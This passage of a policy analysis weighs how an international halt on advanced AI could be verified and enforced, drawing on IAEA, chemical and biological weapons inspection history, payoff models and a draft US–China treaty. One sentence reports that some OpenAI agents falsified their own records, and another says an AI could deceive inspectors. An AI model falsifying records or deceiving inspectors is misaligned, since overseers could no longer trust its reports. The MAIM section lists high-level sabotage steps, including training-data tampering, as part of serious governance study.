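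| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in chemical compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

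The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition. According to the 2001 edition, inspectors aim to sample enough material for a 90% chance of detecting a loss where they need high assurance and a 20% chance where they accept low assurance, with false alarms usually at 5% or less.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that the IAEA's threshold quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. He also points out that the one-month detection goal is longer than a state would need to make weapon parts, yet too short for diplomacy to stop the state. Limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

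### The equivalent goals for AI

Nobody has set official goals of this kind for AI. The draft treaty's ban suggests one possible significant quantity, 10^24 FLOP, which is about 280,000 hours of work by one H100. The conversion time would be the time a group of chips needs to do that work. The table shows how many chips it would take to finish within each of the IAEA's detection goals. The last column shows the same for the earlier example of a frontier model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

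| Time between checks | H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP | H100s needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 380 | 190,000 |
| 3 months | 130 | 63,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 16,000 |

If 10^24 FLOP is the right limit, monthly checks are too slow for any site with more than about 380 chips, and large sites need continuous monitoring, but if only frontier-sized runs matter, monthly checks would be enough for almost any site. The choice of limit therefore matters even more than in the nuclear case, and officials would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

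Counting chips should be fairly easy. Suppose a site has declared a list of 10,000 chips and its owner has secretly removed 100 of them. Inspectors who looked for about 230 chips, chosen at random from the list, would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had removed only 16, inspectors would have to look for about 1,300 to have the same chance.

Accounting for what the chips have done is harder. Cochran explains that plants extracting plutonium from used fuel have an accounting error of 0.5% to 1% of the material they process, so a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity undetected in about a month. Large AI sites have a similar problem, because a tiny unexplained share of their computing time would be enough for a banned run.

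### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992) recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret weapons work in other buildings there. Baute (2004) writes in *Timeline Iraq* that the programme went undetected for a decade because inspectors checked only what states declared.

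After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq much greater powers. When the first team arrived in May, the Iraqis had already stripped the buildings of equipment, but the inspectors noticed that a supposed transformer factory had a suspiciously large electricity supply. After the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs. In June, a second team arrived unannounced at a military camp. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly 100 vehicles loaded with equipment for enriching uranium.

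Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported, or about 40 significant quantities. The discovery was very fast, but the inspectors had Security Council backing and help from foreign intelligence services, and they were dealing with a defeated government.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states provide more information and let inspectors visit undeclared places. States can refuse to sign it. Egypt has refused to sign until Israel joins the NPT or agrees to a nuclear-free zone in the region, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021).

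The agency's later work in Iraq succeeded, but governments ignored its findings. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own investigators found nothing to contradict the agency. Baute adds that during the previous four years, when Iraq had no inspectors, satellite images and defectors' stories were not enough to establish whether it had restarted its programme.

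### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it reported that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990, according to an IAEA briefing to the Security Council. Inspectors' samples of the plutonium and the waste suggested that there was more than it had reported. American satellite images showed two structures that North Korea had left out of the report and disguised with trees, according to a United Nations account.

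North Korea called the structures military installations and refused to let inspectors in. In February 1993, the IAEA's director demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused again. The agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement on 1 April, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within 11 months, largely by measurement. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, software efficiency would double six times in that period. AI inspectors would also lack the kind of evidence that exposed North Korea, because plutonium and its waste preserve traces of how and when they were separated. A chip keeps no comparable trace of the models it has trained, so inspectors who missed a training run would depend on logs that the operator might have altered.

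North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA now watches from a distance, so it can see new construction but cannot stop it. Satellite images show that North Korea began another building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. In June 2026, state media showed an enrichment plant whose layout matched what the IAEA had seen of that building.

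When inspectors lose access, their knowledge quickly becomes less certain, as happened in Iran. After American and Israeli attacks on the country's nuclear sites, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, could say only that almost half of its uranium stockpile was probably still underground at Isfahan (The National, *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars*, 2026). Iran had already accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack. A government that expects its rivals to use inspectors' findings to justify an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out, even if it has little to hide.

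### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty while building the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to check. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

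This history is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. If only 5,000 of them understood its purpose, one important defection in 15 years means that each person's chance of exposing it was about 1 in 75,000 a year, compared with the 1 in 100 used in the earlier whistleblower example. At the Soviet rate, a secret project known to 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of exposure each year. Researchers in more open countries would find it easier to speak out, but secret AI projects are most worrying in places where researchers could not speak out.

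Chemical weapons inspectors have had more success, especially with stocks that governments admitted having. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors soon found traces of substances that Syria had not declared. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but gaps remained. In 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been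 part of the programme. Inspectors had known for a decade that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find out what was missing.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for international control of a whole technology is the plan that American representative Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. Violators would have faced punishment that no country could veto, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working.

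The plan grew out of a US government report that expressed doubt that inspection alone could work. Inspectors would constantly have to judge whether civilian work at state-run plants was hiding a weapons project. If only the authority could run such plants, any plant outside its control would be a violation, whatever it was doing. The draft AI treaty partly follows this logic by treating every large undeclared cluster of chips as a violation. Applying the logic fully would mean having an international body run all the world's large data centres.

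The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before inspections began, while the United States wanted controls first. When a UN commission voted on the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, in December 1946, ten members supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. It then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The plan failed even though only one country had the weapon and everyone had seen what it could do to a city. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to deal with several countries that already have advanced systems, and with much less agreement about the danger.

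### What carries over to AI

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need a scarce physical input, and chips may be easier to control than uranium. Iraq obtained some of its uranium as a by-product of making fertiliser, whereas advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories. Small sites are hard to find in either case. Cochran cites an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could fit into 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts. That much power would run and cool about 70 H100 chips, which could finish a banned training run in under six months.

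Challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, would also be useful for AI, but governments have been reluctant to use them. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request one, but no member did in the convention's first 25 years. National intelligence has done more to uncover secret sites, as in Iraq and North Korea. But inspectors still need to check that intelligence, because American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq in 2003 and the inspectors were right.

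Nuclear accounting works because inspectors can find that stolen plutonium is missing. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. Civilian use also makes AI harder to inspect, because far more organisations use AI chips than handle plutonium. An AI system could also deceive inspectors, which plutonium can't do. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records in July 2026, and a more capable system might do it better.

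The IAEA also has the least access to the states that would matter most for AI. It checks only selected facilities in the United States, China and the three other nuclear-weapon states in the NPT, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. Its record is therefore little evidence of whether the United States and China would accept thorough inspections of each other.

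### Civil aviation as a model

Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. He thinks verification is practically impossible because developers keep their most advanced work secret, AI has both civilian and military uses, and it spreads quickly into many systems. His objection, like Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about prevention, is weaker against limits on large training runs.

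In an essay, Regroup Playbook also considers nuclear-style verification of AI nearly impossible and suggests copying civil aviation. In 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree rules for international flights. The delegates agreed on technical matters such as weather reports and pilots' licences, but left routes and fares to later deals between countries because Britain and the United States could not agree on who should control them. The International Civil Aviation Organization now maintains the common standards, and national regulators enforce them. An AI equivalent would set safety standards and leave disputes over chips and export controls to smaller groups of countries.

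The essay's best idea is to separate accident investigations from blame. Pilots and airlines report near misses because regulators punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct but not honest mistakes. A similar rule might have encouraged OpenAI's staff to report the warning signs they saw in May 2026.

Aviation oversight is a poor model for catching a government or company that wants to hide something, because airlines don't want their aircraft to crash and may lose permission to land abroad if they ignore safety rules. An AI model that a developer uses only for its own research doesn't need access to other countries. Aviation-style standards could make supervision safer and would probably be easier to agree on, but preventing secret self-improvement would still require inspectors.

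### The detection record to expect

An AI inspectorate with good access could reasonably aim to match the IAEA's 90% chance of detection when looking for missing chips at declared sites. It would do worse at finding undeclared sites. Besides Iraq's ten years, there are two nuclear cases from after the Additional Protocol was introduced. Iranian exiles exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, about two years after construction began. Syria spent roughly six years building a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, before the IAEA knew of it. Neither country had the Additional Protocol in force, and in both cases the first warning came from outside the agency.

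These delays roughly fit a 20% chance each year that an undeclared site is exposed, or an average wait of about five years. The estimate is very rough because it is based on three cases and leaves out undiscovered programmes.

The table applies different yearly chances of detection to a secret site with 10,000 H100s. Such a site would need about 19 months to train the frontier model in the earlier example, or about six months if algorithms were three times as efficient.

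| Yearly chance of exposure | Chance of exposure within 19 months | Chance of exposure within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 31% |
| 90% | 97% | 70% |

A large secret AI site should be easier to find than a centrifuge plant because its chips can be tracked and it uses a lot of electricity. A 50% chance of detection each year is a reasonable hope, though only a guess. At that rate, inspectors would probably expose the site before it finished a 19-month run, but not a six-month one. They would rarely find a secret group of a few dozen chips without a tip. A regime with this record could deter many governments and companies from large secret projects, especially in its first years, but it could not be relied on to catch every one in time.

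## Whether governments would join an agreement and enforce it

Inspectors can report a violation, but only governments can punish it. North Korea built a nuclear bomb after the IAEA exposed its false declaration. An AI agreement would depend even more on its most powerful members, because the United States and China would have to accept limits on themselves as well as enforce them on everyone else.

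### When building pays

In an invented example of the choice governments would face, two rival states can each halt or try to build a superintelligence. The first state to build one that it controls gets 100, and if both halt, each gets 0. If either state loses control of its system, both get −1,000.

If the rival halts and p is the chance that building ends in loss of control, building is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p on average, or 100 − 1,100p. That is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 5% expects to gain 45 by breaking the agreement, while one that puts it at 20% expects to lose 120.

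A state has more reason to build if its rival is building. Suppose that a state gets −100 if its rival controls a superintelligence, that two builders are equally likely to finish first, and that only the first system matters. A state that halts while its rival builds then gets −100 × (1 − p) − 1,000p. A state that also builds gets −1,000p, because the expected gain from winning the race offsets the expected loss from losing it. Building is better by 100 × (1 − p), so even a government that expects a disaster has a reason to join a race it can't stop.

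A government that puts the risk, p, above 9% therefore wants to do whatever its rival does, but it has to guess what its rival is doing. In this example, it should halt if it thinks the chance that its rival is halting is more than (1 − p) ÷ 10p.

| Believed risk of losing control | How sure the state must be that its rival has halted |
|---|---|
| 5% | It builds even if it is certain |
| 10% | 90% |
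| 15% | 57% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% |

Governments that are more afraid of AI can accept less proof that a rival is complying with an agreement. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues. A government that used that figure would need to be 90% sure that its rival was complying, which is difficult when inspectors may miss a secret site for years. If it put the chance at 30%, it could accept much weaker inspections.

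An agreement holds only if even its least worried member thinks the risk is too high to justify cheating. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing gains by cheating, and Washington has to expect it to. Progress in safety research could also weaken the agreement. If it lowered the risk estimate of a state that had been content to halt from 20% to 8%, that state would then gain by building, even though 8% is still an enormous risk.

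The 9% depends on the invented values. If a lead is worth 500, a state gains by building at any risk below 33%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. To be that cautious, a state in the example would have to consider losing control about 330,000 times as bad as a lead is good.

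Penalties can persuade a state to halt even if it thinks the risk is low. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of exposing a secret project in time to stop it. A state that puts the risk at 5% is then better off halting only if the penalty exceeds 45. If the chance of exposure is only 20%, the penalty has to exceed 180, which is more than the lead is worth. Few penalties that large could be imposed on the United States or China.

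### Four arrangements

Proposals for AI oversight differ in who would impose the penalties.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who enforces | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Member states set the rules and inspectors check compliance | Member states or the UN Security Council | It faces pressure to join but can stay uninspected |
| Prohibition led by the United States and China | The two governments, by consensus | Member states | It loses access to AI chips and may face sanctions, sabotage or attack |
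| Single joint project | The partner governments | The partners, if they ban rival projects | It misses the benefits and may have to stop its own work |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each powerful state for itself | Each powerful state for itself | It can't opt out, because rivals may sabotage any project that alarms them |

Supporters have described the inspectorate and the joint project in less detail than the other two, so the entries for the inspectorate follow the IAEA's example and those for the joint project are partly guesses.

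International inspections mainly give states more confidence that others are complying. That helps governments that already want a mutual halt, but does little to stop those that would rather build superintelligent AI. India, Pakistan and Israel, for example, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons.

In a joint project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, several governments would develop advanced AI together. Sharing the lead would end the race between the partners, but they could still lose control of what they built. A country left out would have as much to fear from the project as from any other rival. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the idea to the Baruch Plan and say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a purely American project. A commission that advises the US Congress on China has proposed an American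 project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could easily watch the site of such a project by satellite and would not wait quietly for the United States to finish.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a form of deterrence that they believe already exists, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world with AI threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to start.

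Rivals could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for instance by tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

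Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by moving its chips underground. Building there could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

Deterrence works even on governments that aren't worried about losing control, and it doesn't require states to negotiate a treaty. In the payoff example, a state that puts the risk at 1% expects to gain 89 by building if its rival halts. If sabotage would succeed 90% of the time, the expected gain falls to about 9, and a loss of 10 from each successful attack would cancel it.

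*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, however, that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. Acceleration that comes from software alone is hard to see from outside, so a state might notice it too late, or attack a data centre that was only answering customers' questions. A late attack might fail, because bombing a data centre does not delete a model that someone has already copied elsewhere.

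It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because companies are automating their research gradually and nobody has agreed how much automation is too much. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, to be more open about their data centres and to build them far from cities. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

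Better security at AI developers could make deterrence more dangerous. If developers became very good at resisting hackers and spies, states could stop a project only by threatening to bomb it, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Many researchers still want AI companies to improve their security, to keep criminals from stealing models.

### Who would run a prohibition

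Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would set written rules for the same threats. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. The council would set the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work, and either member could veto that body's decisions. The body's head could tighten the limits on chips, training or research in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

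Other countries would have much less influence. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it, so the United States and China could change the obligations of every other member. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that it reflects who holds power over AI and that an agreement with few decision-makers can change quickly. They expect other powerful states to bargain for seats. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

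A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the council could investigate. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

These deadlines would work well against a small country but might achieve very little against one of the two leading members, because a consensus decision apparently needs the accused member's vote, as with surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both governments all the technical body's information and letting each run its own intelligence operation. In practice, each government would judge for itself whether the other was complying, as it would under deterrence.

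### Sanctions and military force

Under the draft, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence may take "Protective Actions". These include hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. Except in an emergency, members would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

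A single member could start such an attack without the council's approval. The council would review it afterwards, but the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The definitions also leave a lot of room for abuse. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission counts as trying to build a superintelligence. The limit is below what DeepSeek-V3 took to train, so a state could claim a legal basis for attacking a data centre that was training a fairly ordinary model. The state would still have to show that the attack was necessary and proportionate.

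Scher and colleagues base these powers on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects a state's right to defend itself if "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this covers threats that are still developing. A country outside the treaty would not have agreed to accept an attack peacefully, and might well treat it as the start of a war.

Supporters of the draft treaty reply that states would consider force with or without it. MIRI's *Summary* presents the treaty as a way to avoid war, because it gives frightened governments other options. Scher and colleagues add that stating the threat of force openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty limit how force is used. Clear rules would probably prevent some attacks made in panic, but they might also encourage others, because a government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centre could say that the rival had agreed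 to such attacks by joining the treaty.

As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite American and allied operations against Iraq and Iran, including the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the air strikes of June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. Military enforcement is therefore least credible between the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence. An attack could also leave inspectors unsure which chips and copied models had survived, just as the strikes on Iran left them unsure what had happened to its uranium.

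A register of data centres would also help attackers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as an advantage, because chips gathered in a few known places are easier to disable. But that would give a government that feared its rivals a reason not to register its data centres.

### Leaving the treaty and ending the halt

Members could leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip factories. The remaining members could attack the state if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

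These withdrawal terms go well beyond those of existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice rather than a year. Scher and colleagues admit that strict terms are hard to enforce, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is hard to believe that the United States or China would dismantle its AI industry in order to leave an agreement, and a government determined to leave might not give the year's notice either.

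Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that permanently disable the chips in each other's data centres. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Or members could put important data centres in other countries, which would confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. These options would make leaving less tempting, but a state would have to trust its rivals not to use them in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

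The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue the work. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

The draft leaves open the details of when the limits could be relaxed, and nobody knows how to test alignment methods for a superintelligence before one exists. The council would have to agree unanimously to relax the limits, so either government could keep the halt going if the other's resolve weakened temporarily. But a government convinced that the conditions had been met could lose patience with the other's veto and leave the agreement.

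### Countries that stay outside

A treaty might still work if some countries refused to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, argues that members could keep AI chips from non-members because so few companies can make them. Chips that non-members already had would wear out or become obsolete. Without enough chips, a country couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

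Members could also make joining attractive by sharing their data centres for permitted uses and helping poorer countries pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not sell AI services to members, and would eventually face the sanctions and sabotage described in the draft. Members would discourage their AI researchers from moving to those countries, and could arrest people who did forbidden research there. They would also fund safer work for former AI developers, which would make those developers more expensive to recruit.

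The group acknowledges that countries outside the treaty could undermine it. Members might secretly move their research to a country without inspectors. Companies there could offer cheaper services because they wouldn't have to comply with the rules, and companies in member countries would then lobby against the treaty. Monitoring even harmless non-members would cost money. If a non-member kept improving its algorithms, it could eventually overcome its shortage of chips, although the group thinks this would take many years.

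This argument is persuasive for countries that depend on imported chips, but it assumes that the United States, China and their close allies have all joined. If China stayed out, the coalition would have to pressure a country with its own AI companies and a growing chip industry, which US export controls give China a strong reason to keep expanding. The group cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of pressure on an outsider, but those sanctions failed even though most of the world took part.

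Partial membership also makes the concentration of power more obvious. Two governments would decide which countries could own large numbers of AI chips and what they could use them for. A country without a seat on the council might reasonably object to that, even if it agreed with Scher and colleagues that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more. It would have more reason to accept the treaty if the council gave other members a vote on amendments, though that would slow decisions.

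### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

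US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

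Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent described a narrower agreement that a person must always be involved in the decision to launch a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

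The military promise could prevent a disaster, but it has little to do with self-improvement. Every weapon could stay under human command while a company's AI systems built its next model. Xi's words are broad enough to cover that case, but they don't specify what either country should do about it. None of the announced results of these meetings commits either country to slow AI development, limit training or admit inspectors.

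American officials have also said fairly plainly that they don't want to slow down. After the September meeting, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said that people were using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead.

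Supporters of a treaty can still see the incident channel and the military promise as a beginning. Scher and colleagues imagine governments building up to an agreement in stages, and both measures resemble parts of the early ones. Those stages include a joint declaration on responsible AI, secure communication channels, annual confidential reports on the most dangerous systems, and advance notice between the two governments of large training runs. The reports and notices would be a more serious test, because each government would have to reveal information its rival wants.

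As of late November, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the US government had cut back the summit's agenda by July and presented the summit as a backdrop for that meeting. AsiaOne mentions unfinished business, which concerns tariffs.

### Positions at the United Nations

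Many other governments want stronger rules. At the opening of the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and more joined later. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. French President Emmanuel Macron also wanted stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, describes these positions in the institute's *Statement*.

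The governments that want rules disagree about what kind. Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI, while Singapore proposed a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves the details for later. Germany wanted compulsory testing and incident reports. Britain suggested global principles. Most of these proposals would support supervision, but none would create inspectors able to search an American or Chinese data centre.

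Aguirre wants governments to stop recursive self-improvement. He proposes that every country require licences for AI development and exclude from its market companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. A country can close its own market without US or Chinese approval, and doing so would hurt companies that earn money in many countries. It would have less effect on a secret government project, or on a company that expected self-improvement to be worth more than its foreign customers.

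The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply the chip industry and could in principle set safety conditions on what they sell, much as the United States already sets conditions for its own purposes. But all three depend on the United States for their defence, so they would find it hard to impose conditions that it opposed.

### Calls to slow down

Some of the pressure on governments comes from inside the AI companies. In 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of leading developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A request for the ability to slow down is easier for a government to accept than a demand for an immediate halt.

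Amodei went further in his September essay and called for a slowdown. Later that month, he, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The companies have a commercial interest in rules that also bind their competitors, but a mutual slowdown would need such rules.

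The usual objection is that a country that slows down gives its lead to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues make a version of this argument against voluntary pauses. Some developers propose to stop once a model shows dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, but armed forces want those abilities.

How much a country risks by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, two 90-day waits between models, or three 60-day waits, would use up the American lead if Chinese developers never waited. The margin may be larger if Bessent is right that China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", because a shortage of chips would make it harder for Chinese companies to overtake American ones that slowed down for a few months.

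The United States might therefore be able to slow down briefly on its own, but not for years. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down too and let others verify that it had, and neither government has offered to do that.
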